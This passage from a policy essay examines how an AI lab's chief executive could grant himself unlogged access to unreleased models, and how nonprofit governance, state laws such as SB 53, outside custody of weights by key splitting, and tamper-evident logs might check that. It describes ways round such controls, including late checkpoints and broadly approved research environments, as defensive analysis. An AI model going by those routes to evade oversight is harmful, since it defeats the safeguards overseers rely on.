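Christiano's appointment probably matters more than that count suggests. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center and later evaluated frontier models for the US government, so he understands the significance of a missing audit log. The OpenAI Foundation also put him on the SSC and made him a non-voting observer on the company's board, which lets him hear the board's discussions without owing a director's duties to the company.

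A stock market listing would test these arrangements again. OpenAI's chief financial officer told employees in August that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that both the Foundation's Class N powers and the SSC's contractual rights will survive. Under the memorandum, OpenAI would generally need the Foundation's written approval to give its leaders special stock that let them elect directors, as Anthropic did for its founders. It would also have to give California 21 days' notice if the new stock materially reduced the Foundation's rights. The EyesOnOpenAI coalition doesn't think these protections are enough and, in a statement from the Economic Security Project, asked Bonta to revisit the memorandum before any listing.

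### Weissman's objection and the states' reply

Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in October 2025. He told the Associated Press that he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. In a letter urging both attorneys general to reject an earlier plan, Public Citizen argued that OpenAI had clearly functioned as a for-profit since at least November 2023, when its board dismissed and then reinstated Altman.

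Kolter's testimony weakens the claim that there is no evidence, because a committee of the nonprofit did delay the company's products. But Weissman's broader worry, that people with a stake in the business won't restrain it, is better supported. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten directors on the Foundation's board before Christiano joined as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. At the same trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. His description fits poorly with the nonprofit's role, since its committee is supposed to approve the company's safety decisions.

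The usual reply is that state officials can enforce the terms even if the directors won't, and Bonta has shown that he will take OpenAI to court. He opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026, served a subpoena, and sued both the Foundation and the company on November 16. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. OpenAI's spokesman said the suit singled the company out for a problem that every major lab has identified.

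The suit is better evidence of the attorney general's willingness to act than of the memorandum's effect. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which also apply to companies that no nonprofit controls. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. A leader who rewrites the policy before acting avoids the accusation of breaking it, but he may still be accused of misleading the public if the company has said publicly that it monitors such models.

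Bonta also alleges that OpenAI has "thwarted" his investigation, answering his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If his account is right, an attorney general with subpoenas struggled to learn the details of an attack that the victim had disclosed publicly. He would start with much less information if he were investigating an exemption that only a handful of employees knew about.

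### The exemption at OpenAI

If OpenAI's chief executive gave himself and two colleagues the same exemption from logs and approvals, he might be breaching the SSC's approval right, but only people who have read the contract could tell. The attorney general would get no notice, because control, the mission and the committee's authority would not change.

An employee who objects has better people to contact than at most companies. Kolter and Christiano both sit on the SSC but not on the company's board, and both would understand the problem. The SSC could demand that the logs be restored as a mitigation measure. Because of the mission-only duty, the company's directors would struggle to defend the exemption as a way to keep an acquisition confidential.

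If the chief executive refused, the company's board could dismiss him, and the Foundation could replace directors who protected him. But a majority of the Foundation's board is six people, so Kolter and Christiano would need four votes from colleagues who also sit on the company's board and might be voting to remove themselves. They could also go to Bonta or Jennings, who don't depend on the chief executive. Bonta sued about four months after the Hugging Face attack, which is quick for a state but slow for this purpose. Even then, a court could restore logging only from that point on.

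### Google, Meta and xAI

Google, Meta and xAI have no comparable trust or controlling nonprofit. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority of the votes at Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority at Meta. Elon Musk controls xAI, which gave up its status as a public benefit corporation. If Zuckerberg or Musk ordered the same exemption, he could vote out any director who objected. Google is somewhat different because neither founder is its chief executive. Page and Brin could use their votes to remove a chief executive who abused his access, but no one else has enough votes to remove them.

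## Published security commitments that the law makes enforceable

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. It requires them to publish a framework that describes how they manage severe risks and secure their models, and to follow it. Their leaders can still change the security rules, but the companies must explain any material change to the framework. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's briefing *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard because developers operate their models nationwide.

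There is a good case for letting companies change their security rules as long as they disclose the changes. Security rules have to change quickly. OpenAI tightened several of its own within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face, and a rule set by law a year earlier might have got in the way. Legislators also know much less than a company's engineers about which controls work. Under SB 53, the people who know the systems write the rules and the state enforces them. A chief executive who thinks that requiring a second approver slows research can drop the requirement if he is willing to tell customers, employees and journalists. If he isn't willing, that is some evidence that the change is a bad idea.

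### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 places its main duties on "large frontier developers". The law's full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines these as companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Each of them must publish a frontier AI framework that covers ten topics. One is how the company secures unreleased model weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties" (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). Others include how the company reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively in-house, how it manages the catastrophic risks of that use, and how its internal governance ensures that all of this happens.

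The clause usefully mentions internal parties, since security plans often concentrate on outside hackers. But it covers only altering or moving the weights, so it doesn't apply to an executive who just runs the model. The word "unauthorized" also adds little protection, because executives can have themselves authorized.

The topics on internal use fit his case better, but they concern catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines narrowly. The risk must involve a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. In that incident, the model must also give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escape its developer's or user's control, or, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. The definition might therefore not cover a leader who used a model to help him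 seize power and supervised it closely throughout.

A company must follow the framework it publishes. If it doesn't, only California's attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation. This legal enforcement is the biggest difference from the voluntary frameworks that companies published before 2026.

The company must review its framework at least once a year. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. This is weaker than Anthropic's 2025 commitment to publish any new version of its policy before it took effect. On its face, the statute lets a leader work under looser rules for a month before anyone outside the company has to be told. It doesn't define "material" or require any official to accept the justification.

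Companies may also redact what they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must then describe the kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. Details of access controls are an obvious thing to redact, and redacting them is often justified, since a list of the people who can approve access to weights would help a thief decide whom to bribe.

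A separate provision bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how well a company follows its framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that switched off logging for three people would therefore take a legal risk if it kept telling the public that it monitors all use of its unreleased models.

California also receives some information that the public doesn't. A large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. If nobody at the company assesses the risk of an executive's exemption, the company has no assessment of it to summarize. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but unauthorized access to model weights counts as one only if it results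 in death or injury.

### Who can safely report a leader

Anthropic's directors and OpenAI's safety committee can undo a bad order only if somebody tells them about it, and SB 53 protects some of the people who might. The California Governor's Office (2025) listed whistleblower protection and the civil penalty together under accountability when Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill. The whistleblower protection may well matter more than the penalty when a leader rewrites access rules.

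A frontier developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" for reporting a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with the power to investigate, and must have reasonable cause to believe what she reports. If she shows in court that the report contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway. A judge can grant her temporary relief while the case continues, and an appeal doesn't suspend that relief.

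Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, but they don't have to share a report with an officer accused in it. This design suits the present problem because the other directors could learn of the chief executive's exemption before he knew anyone had complained. However, they might have to wait three months, and the company would rely on whoever runs the channel to keep the report from him.

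SB 53's definition of a covered employee includes only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A head of security probably qualifies, but the IT administrator who creates the unlogged accounts may not. If not, she would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves intact. SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to journalists.

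### New York and Illinois

The three state laws have nearly identical lists of what a framework must cover. They differ more in who checks it.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| What the company describes | How it "approaches" each topic | "In detail", how it "handles" each topic | How it "approaches" each topic |
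| Material change | Publish with a justification within 30 days | Same | Same |
| Regular outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who sues for it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and at the same time agreed with legislators to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she thought the original imposed broad obligations without enough specificity. The amended law, which she signed on March 27, 2026, closely tracks California's in many respects, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets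 a California Makeover* (2026). It omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Both would have helped hold labs to their published commitments.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an office within the Department of Financial Services with power to make rules. The office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency, and it could plausibly require companies to report any exemption from logging or approval for unreleased models. Companies would probably object that the office was stretching a transparency law to cover their IT settings, but a duty to report a change is much milder than a veto over it. If the office chooses to use it, this power seems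 the most promising way in the three statutes to address changes too detailed to appear in the published framework.

Illinois instead relies on auditors. A large developer must retain an independent third party every year to audit its compliance and assess its internal controls (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted report and send it to the state. The version the state senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted copies of published documents. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. However, the developer may require auditors to work on its premises and may restrict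 note-taking and copying.

Before the bill passed, John Curran, the Republican leader in the Illinois Senate, complained that nothing in it would stop his next-door neighbour from acting as an auditor. Legislators added qualifications for auditors, but WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* reports that a representative of TechNet, an industry group, still echoed his concern afterwards. Even a qualified auditor measures compliance against the company's own framework, so a company that has promised little will pass easily. The assessment of internal controls could reveal more, because an auditor can ask who is able to bypass the logs, whatever the framework promises. Establishing whether the answer can be trusted is a harder, technical problem.

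### California's auditors and Europe's code

California has started to regulate AI auditors but doesn't require frontier developers to hire any. On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors and, from January 2029, bars unregistered auditors from auditing compliance with state law. SB 813 lets the state designate independent verification organizations. An analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described these organizations as super-auditors, able to judge whether a system goes beyond minimum compliance.

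Companies could have several reasons to hire an auditor anyway. Under one of the new laws, an audit can help reduce a company's liability for harm, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. AB 1405 also makes auditors' independence more credible by barring them from reviewing their own earlier work and from assigning anyone who held material responsibility for the subject at the audited company in the previous 12 months. On September 18, Newsom ordered his officials to speed up both laws, making some deadlines about a year earlier, and raised the possibility of embedding verification organizations at frontier companies. An inspector based at the company would be far more likely to hear about a new exemption than one who visits once a year.

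Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, argued that the state can't expect industry to "grade its own homework", as CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), it feared that California would have its own rules while national and international standards were still developing. This is a reasonable worry about cost, but OpenAI supported both bills even though it would bear some of that cost.

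The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In its safety and security chapter, signatories commit to protecting unreleased weights against insiders as well as outsiders. The chapter lists measures such as limiting access to the weights and running background checks on people who have it. Signatories also promise to give the EU's AI Office unredacted access to their framework, and to any update, within five business days of confirming either. This is much faster than the American deadline, and it lets the regulator notice loosened rules that are redacted from the public version. But an exemption in the identity system needn't appear in the framework or its updates, so the regulator could miss it.

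### The company writes the promise

All of these laws bind a company mainly to a text it has written. The American statutes require companies to describe their practices on each topic but set no minimum standard for those practices.

Suppose a company's framework contains the sentence "We restrict access to unreleased models and monitor their use in proportion to risk." In January the internal standard requires two approvers for each user and requires logs to be kept for a year. In March the head of security cuts log retention to a week, requires only one approver for senior staff and exempts the chief executive's office from logging. The company can argue that the sentence is still true because it has decided senior staff pose little risk. Since it changed only the internal standard, it doesn't have to publish or justify the change.

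Suppose the framework had promised that two people approve every user of an unreleased model and that the company logs every session for a year, with no exception for executives. The same changes would then breach the framework as soon as someone used the model under the new rules. The company would have to restore the controls or publish a weaker promise and explain it.

SB 53 gives company lawyers a good reason to prefer vague commitments, because the attorney general can fine a company for breaking its promises and vague promises are hard to break. New York's requirement to describe practices "in detail" favors specificity, but nobody knows yet how much detail will satisfy the attorney general or a court.

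Companies sometimes publish exact commitments. Anthropic, for example, has committed to two-party authorization for access to weights, although an order that let three people run a model without logs wouldn't contradict that commitment. When Anthropic loosened its ASL-3 standard in May 2025, outsiders could see the change because the earlier text was so specific that the company had to revise it. If Anthropic made a similar change today, SB 53 would also require it to publish a justification if the change was material.

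### Reputation, lawsuits and employees

Defenders of disclosure can reply that the law doesn't have to catch every change, because publication helps other people act. Customers and journalists can compare a vague framework with a competitor's, and researchers deciding where to work can ask why one company promises to log its executives' use and another doesn't.

In litigation, a plaintiff or prosecutor can also demand the internal standard, the record of who changed it and messages about the change, and compare them with what the company told the public. A chief executive may not order a change if he expects outsiders to read the order later. But discovery only begins once someone has a reason to sue, and it can't recover logs that the company never created. It can also be slow, as the dispute over Bonta's subpoenas to OpenAI suggests.

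The defenders' best argument is that a published promise tells the whole staff what the company has committed to. An administrator ordered to turn off logging can refuse more easily if she can point to a sentence that forbids it than if she merely thinks the order unwise. If she or a colleague reports the order, they are reporting a violation of the law, which is much easier to establish than a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe.

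This works only if the framework's wording is exact. If the wording is vague, the administrator can't show that the order violates anything, so her protection is less certain. Vague wording therefore weakens the position of the people most likely to object to a change, and it also spares the company from having to publish that change.

The fines don't make up for this. A penalty of $1 million is less than a millionth of Anthropic's valuation at its listing, and the company would pay it rather than the executive who gave the order. Bad publicity could cost the company far more, which would matter to an executive in a commercial race but much less to one trying to take power.

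### Enforcement and federal pre-emption

Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI has come closest so far to testing these ideas. An attorney general could make much the same accusations under SB 53, but the caption of his complaint cites older state laws. One advantage of the older laws is that they let him ask a judge to change OpenAI's practices, whereas SB 53's penalty section provides only for monetary penalties. If prosecutors continue to prefer the older laws, SB 53 may matter mainly because it makes companies publish the statements on which such lawsuits depend.

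The requirement to publish a justification for any material change is also due to be tested, because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI was tightening security at the time, so it may find the revision easy to justify. Outsiders would learn more about how seriously anyone takes the requirement if a company had to justify weakening an access rule.

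Congress could override the state laws entirely. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois passed its law even though the Trump administration strongly opposed state regulation of AI developers. In December 2025 Trump had signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though a president can't repeal a state law by order.

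In September 2026, both Newsom and OpenAI were still calling for national rules. Xinhua reports that OpenAI wanted Congress to adopt mandatory safety requirements based on what models can do. California and New York can already let companies meet their incident-reporting duties by following a federal standard that is at least as strict. A federal law could also keep the duty to publish and obey a framework. If Congress barred the states from regulating without replacing their rules, companies could return to voluntary promises, and employees would lose the protections that depend on SB 53.

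### Three accounts and a vague framework

SB 53 doesn't require a chief executive in California to get anyone's consent before ordering unlogged, single-approval access for himself and two colleagues. If the company's published framework is vague, the order doesn't change it, so he has no change to publish. He also has no incident to report, because the weights haven't been moved and nobody has died. The head of security could go to the attorney general, but would have to argue that three people using a model without logs pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe.

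If the framework's wording is exact, the order breaches the company's promise as soon as one of the three uses the model. The chief executive might amend the framework the same afternoon to avoid this. SB 53 gives him 30 days to publish the amendment and doesn't specify which version binds the company in the meantime. If the new version does, access without logs would be lawful during that month.

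He has to explain himself at the end of the month. If he wanted secrecy for an acquisition, he would probably rather keep the logs and restrict who can read them than announce that he had exempted himself. If he was planning something worse, he could miss the deadline and let the company risk a $1 million penalty. From 2028, an auditor working under the Illinois law might find the three accounts, but the auditor would have to see the real list of accounts, and the next audit could be almost a year away.

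## Outside custody of model weights

A chief executive can give himself access to a model because the people who control it work for him. A custodian holds an asset for others under rules it did not write. If a custodian held the key to the model's weights, the chief executive would need the cooperation of a party that does not work for him, as well as that of his staff.

The case for outside custody is largely that a custodian gets the request before access starts. By the time somebody reports a bad order to a director or an attorney general, the chief executive may have used the model for weeks. The custodian only has to check the request against written conditions, not judge the chief executive's character. Custody also gives an honest leader some protection, since a thief who steals his password can't open the weights either. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear that AI will free a leader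 from needing other people's help, and custody would counter this by making him rely on people he can't fire.

### The rule for investment advisers

Finance has long separated the people who manage assets from the people who hold them. If an investment adviser held her clients' money as well as choosing what to buy with it, she could spend it and tell them it was still there. Rule 206(4)-2 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) therefore requires her to keep it with someone else. Under the rule, an adviser commits fraud if she has custody of clients' funds or securities and no "qualified custodian" maintains them (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). An adviser with authority to withdraw the money counts as having custody even if a bank holds it.

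Qualified custodians have included banks, registered broker-dealers, registered futures commission merchants and certain foreign financial institutions, according to Legal 500's *Keys To The Kingdom* (2026). They keep each client's assets in a separate account, or in an account that contains only clients' assets. The client's investment adviser must have good reason to believe that the custodian sends the client a statement at least once a quarter, which the client can compare with the adviser's figures.

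An independent accountant also visits once a year, without warning, to check that the assets exist, and must report any material discrepancy to the SEC within one business day. In 2003 the SEC excused advisers from this surprise examination if their custodians sent statements directly to clients. In 2009, after Bernard Madoff's fraud, it restored the annual examination for most advisers with custody.

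### Madoff and FTX

Madoff's firm was both the adviser and the custodian. It could hold clients' securities because it was a registered broker-dealer, and as custodian it sent clients statements listing trades it had never made. When the scheme collapsed in December 2008, the statements showed balances of about $65 billion, most of which had never existed. The accountant who certified the firm's books later admitted that he hadn't properly audited them.

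The SEC still lets a firm related to the adviser act as custodian, but its 2009 rule added conditions when it does. One required the accountant to be supervised by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors. Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Crypto Custody Rules For Investment Advisers And Regulated Funds* reports that the SEC has since proposed dropping that condition.

The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 is closer to the problem at an AI lab, because insiders changed the software. FTX held its customers' deposits and automatically closed out a customer's positions when losses used up the collateral, which stopped any one customer from losing other people's money. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran FTX, also owned most of a trading firm called Alameda Research. At his trial in 2023, FTX co-founder Gary Wang testified that Bankman-Fried had told him and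 another engineer to write an exception for Alameda into the code. The exception let Alameda's balance fall below zero, and Alameda drew billions of dollars that belonged to customers. Bankman-Fried publicly claimed that Alameda's account was like everyone else's.

The exception needed only a few people, and the controls kept working for everyone else, so customers had no reason to suspect it. Outsiders could likewise have no reason to suspect an exemption from a lab's usage logs.

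A custodian protects an asset only if it has instructions to refuse the manager. Putting the deposits in a bank would not have been enough by itself. Some customers did wire their money to bank accounts, but Alameda controlled those accounts, and the banks followed its instructions as they normally would.

### Funds that hold their own securities

Rule 17f-2, which dates from 1947, lets mutual funds and similar companies keep their own investments (Code of Federal Regulations, *Custody of investments by registered management investment company*). The fund must keep its securities separate from anyone else's property, in a vault or other depository that a bank or another supervised company maintains. Its board must pass a resolution naming the people who may have access to the securities, up to a maximum of five. At least two of them must act together, one of them an officer of the fund.

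Whoever deposits or withdraws a security signs a serially numbered form giving the date and time, the security, the purpose of any withdrawal and the name of anyone who received the security. The form goes promptly to an officer or director who isn't one of the five. An independent accountant examines the securities at least three times a year, at least twice without notice, and reports each examination to the SEC. SEC staff may also inspect them at any time.

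The rule also treats a fund as its own custodian, subject to all of these conditions, if a bank holds the securities but the fund's staff can withdraw them just by signing a receipt. That would be a good test for AI labs too. A lab still has custody of its weights if a cloud company releases the key whenever the lab's head of security asks for it.

A lab could adopt most of these conditions without giving a key to anyone outside. The chief executive and his two colleagues could be among the five people with access, but only if the board named them, and someone outside the group would receive a record of every entry. This would be cheaper than outside custody and much easier for a lab to accept. However, other people guard the building that holds the fund's securities, while a lab would rely on administrators who report to the chief executive to enforce its resolution.

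Few funds use the rule. According to Legal 500's *SEC Proposes to Modernize Custody Rules, Including as to Crypto Assets* (2026), fund boards have not embraced an option that makes them responsible for safekeeping. Funds can hire a bank as custodian instead, but AI labs have no established industry of custodians for model weights.

### Assets that don't fit in a vault

The SEC has had trouble extending custody to new kinds of assets. In March 2023 it proposed a "safeguarding rule" that would have widened the adviser rule from funds and securities to nearly everything in a client's account. National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Safeguarding Rule Amending Custody Rule* lists cryptocurrency and physical assets among the assets covered. The proposed rule would also have required a written agreement between the custodian and the adviser, which was uncommon at the time.

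Property investors pointed out that a bank cannot physically hold an office building. Real Estate Roundtable's *"Safeguarding Rule" Withdrawal* reports that industry groups called the idea "preposterous", and that others objected to its treatment of digital assets and its cost to small firms. The SEC withdrew the proposal and many others in June 2025, and its *Withdrawal of Proposed Regulatory Actions* stated that it did not intend to issue final rules on any of them. Proskauer's *SEC Withdraws Fourteen Rule Proposals* explains that any later attempt would require a new proposal and a new round of public comment.

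On October 1, 2026, the SEC proposed new custody rules, mainly for crypto assets. An adviser could hold a client's crypto assets herself if no qualified custodian would take them. She would have to check every quarter whether one had become available and, if so, move the assets as soon as reasonably practicable. She could not keep the assets herself just because a custodian was too expensive (A&O Shearman, *SEC Proposes Crypto Asset Custody Framework For Investment Advisers And Regulated Funds*, 2026). At least two people would have to authorise each transfer, and the adviser would need procedures to stop departing staff from keeping access to the keys. These terms may change because the public can comment until December 7 (Dechert, *Proposed Custody Rules For Investment Advisers And Registered Funds*, 2026).

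Model weights are more like crypto assets than share certificates, because control depends on who has a secret key. Legal 500 reports that, under one proposal, an adviser with any portion of the necessary keys would count as having custody. The proposal also suggests how regulators could start if no suitable custodian exists. They could let labs hold their own weights under strict conditions, then require them to hand over the keys once a qualified outsider offers to take them.

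### Giving the keys to someone else

The lab would first encrypt every copy of a model's weights, and an outsider would hold the decryption key. The outsider wouldn't need a copy of the weights, which answers much of an objection to escrow in *Proof of Retention*, a LessWrong post about how labs could prove that they had preserved old models. The post favours mathematical proofs over escrow, partly because escrow creates new copies that somebody could steal.

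A cloud host could act as custodian, since it already runs the machines. However, Amazon, Google and Microsoft have stakes in the labs whose models they host, and they sell AI products of their own. Google also runs its own models in its own data centres, so making its cloud division their custodian would repeat Madoff's arrangement, in which his own firm held his clients' assets. A separate company with no other business in AI would be more independent, but it would have to protect extremely valuable weights from theft.

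Splitting the key reduces the need to trust any one custodian. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. If two people must act together, whoever splits the key treats it as a number, *s*, picks another number, *a*, at random, and draws the line *f*(*x*) = *s* + *ax*. Each keyholder gets a different point on the line, excluding the point at *x* = 0. Any two points determine the line and therefore *s*, where it crosses the vertical axis. One point alone reveals nothing about *s*, because a line through it could cross the axis anywhere. In practice, the arithmetic is done modulo a large prime number. If *k* keyholders must act together, a polynomial of degree *k* − 1 replaces the line.

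The lab would want a veto, because otherwise the outsiders could unlock its model without it. The lab could hold one half of the key and divide the other half among three outsiders, any two of whom could reconstruct that half. The outsiders might be a custody company, a university and, at Anthropic, the trust. The chief executive would then need two of them to agree, and one could go offline or go bankrupt without shutting the lab down.

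Splitting the key protects it only until someone combines the pieces. If that happened on the chief executive's computer, he could save the whole key and would not need the other holders again. The pieces have to be combined inside hardware that uses the key without revealing it and can prove which software it is running.

Companies already sell much of the technology for outside custody. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the company that owns a model encrypts it and writes the conditions for releasing the key. The key goes only to an approved program on approved hardware with the approved policy settings. This protects a lab from whoever operates the machines, but it doesn't restrain the lab's leaders, who can have the conditions rewritten. To restrain them, someone else would have to control the conditions.

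The conditions might let the custodians release the key only to software that logs every session, requires a second approver and has no function for exporting the weights. The release could expire after a day, so the custodians could cut off a program that turned out to be unsafe. A good contract would also say who may change the conditions. At OpenAI, for example, changes could require consent from the Safety and Security Committee and 30 days' notice. These terms would give outsiders control over the settings in the identity system.

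### How this differs from software escrow

Labs could point to an older practice called software escrow and claim that they already do something similar. To protect a customer that depends on its program, a supplier deposits a copy of the source code with an escrow agent, who gives it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the program.

Software escrow protects customers from losing access to software, but the supplier keeps its own copy and can use it however it likes. A lab that deposited its weights this way would have as much power over its model as before, and one more copy to protect. Outside custody could stop a chief executive only if the lab gave up its ability to open the weights alone.

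### How well the comparison holds

Shares can stay in a vault for years, but a lab uses its weights all day on thousands of chips. Two people can't sign a numbered form for every user query, so the custodian would have to approve the software in advance and let it run. That is practical for a finished model that serves customers, since the software changes fairly slowly and the lab tests each version anyway.

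Outside custody is much harder to apply to research, because researchers write new programs every day to train a model further, test it or look inside it, and many of these programs need direct access to the weights. Reviewing each program would slow research drastically, but if the custodians approved a general research environment, an engineer loyal to the lab's leaders could use the model inside it for almost anything. A lab would probably give up custody of its public models long before its unreleased ones, which matter most here.

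Custody is also harder to arrange for weights than for shares, because shares exist before an adviser handles them, whereas a lab makes its own weights and changes them throughout training. The lab saves many intermediate versions, called checkpoints, and the last few may be nearly as capable as the finished model. If custody begins only when the lab declares a model finished, the lab's leaders can keep an earlier checkpoint. To prevent this, the custodians would have to control the keys from the start of training, and somebody would have to make sure that the lab wasn't training another model elsewhere.

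An accountant's inspection also wouldn't detect copying. An accountant who counts an adviser's shares will notice if any have been stolen, but if a chief executive copies the weights, the original is still there. The proofs in *Proof of Retention* have the same limit, since they show that a lab still has a file, not that nobody else has it. To detect copying, an examiner would have to check every decryption and every large data transfer, using records that the lab can't alter.

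Custody of model weights would also lack an outside client. Custody rules protect investors from the people who manage their money, and the investors get the statements and complain if something is missing. A lab owns its weights, so under an ordinary contract the custodian would report to the executives it was supposed to restrain. The statements would have to go to someone else with a reason to read them, such as Anthropic's trustees or, at OpenAI, Kolter and Christiano of the safety committee.

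Like an adviser's custodian, a custodian of model weights would depend on its client for fees. Advisers can change custodians, but the law requires them to have one, and a replacement must meet the same standards. No comparable law applies to weights, so a lab's leaders could replace a strict custodian with a more lenient one or stop using one altogether. That would give the custodian a reason to be lenient. Requiring the safety committee's consent to end the custody contract would help, as long as the chief executive couldn't get the committee to agree. A statute would be stronger because the chief executive couldn't negotiate changes to it.

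Given these problems, custody looks quite good for stopping a leader from secretly running a finished model, but much weaker while the model is still in training. It would help least when a lab is rushing for commercial reasons. The custodians could keep the second approver and the logs in place, but the lab could truthfully argue that the delays were helping its competitors, and two of the three outsiders might well agree to relax the conditions.

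### Who has proposed it

No frontier developer seems to have given outsiders keys that its own leaders can't recover. *An AGI kill switch with defined security properties*, another LessWrong post, proposes a more ambitious form of key splitting, in which an advanced AI is trained and run entirely under fully homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on data without decrypting it. Several keyholders would have to act together before anyone could use the system, and the weights would be useless to a thief without the key.

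*An AGI kill switch with defined security properties* is about shutting down a dangerous AI, but the same keyholders could refuse a chief executive. The scheme would also cover training, because the weights would never exist in a usable form without the key. However, it relies on homomorphic encryption, which is far too slow today to train or run a frontier model. In the post's discussion, a defender of the scheme argued that physical keys would create a worse bottleneck, but agreed that hardware flaws and side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from signals such as a chip's power use, were a major limitation.

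Ordinary encryption with protected hardware is much more practical, and a lab could begin with one finished model that it doesn't plan to change. This trial would show how often custodians delay legitimate work, which nobody has good numbers on, but it wouldn't show whether custody could cover research.

### Asking the custodians

Suppose the chief executive of a lab that has adopted the full arrangement orders unlogged access for himself and two colleagues. The head of security amends the internal standard and an administrator creates the three accounts, as before. But the logging is part of the approved software, and a version without it doesn't meet the conditions, so the hardware doesn't get the key and the three of them can't use the model without logging.

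If the chief executive asks for new conditions, the custodians must consult the safety committee, which learns of his request at least 30 days before any access could begin. If he is working on a confidential acquisition, the committee could offer him logs that only an outside lawyer may read, and he would have little reason to refuse.

A lab leader planning a coup would probably never ask the custodians for access. He might have a trusted researcher run a checkpoint from late in training that the lab hadn't yet encrypted, or use the finished model inside a research environment that the custodians had approved in general terms. Neither requires him to break the encryption or persuade an outsider. If the lab signed an ordinary service contract with the custodians, he could also cancel it, wait out the notice period and collect the key.

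## Tamper-evident records and outside checks of policy changes

Labs may never appoint custodians, partly because custodians can refuse a chief executive. A less demanding proposal lets leaders change the access rules as long as somebody outside the company finds out. The lab would record every change in a log that nobody can edit without being detected, and outsiders would check the log against what the lab does.

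The best argument for tamper-evident records and outside checks is that the other safeguards depend on people, such as directors and attorneys general, who lack information more than power. With a reliable record, they would hear of a bad exemption even if no employee reported it. Leaders could still loosen a rule at night if engineers were locked out of a failing system. Nobody would have to judge in advance whether the change was wise, and a leader with a good reason could write it down.

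### A log of eight policy changes

The standard way to build such a log is with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing even one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash under a modern function. A lab can therefore publish the hash of a confidential document today and prove years later that it hasn't altered the document.

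A hash tree combines many hashes into one. The IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), an internet standard, describes it as a binary tree in which every node above the bottom row is a hash of its children. Suppose a lab changes its access policy eight times in a year, and the sixth change exempts three accounts from usage logs. For each change, the lab writes an entry with the date, the old and new settings, and the names of the people who ordered and made the change. It then computes the tree in four steps.

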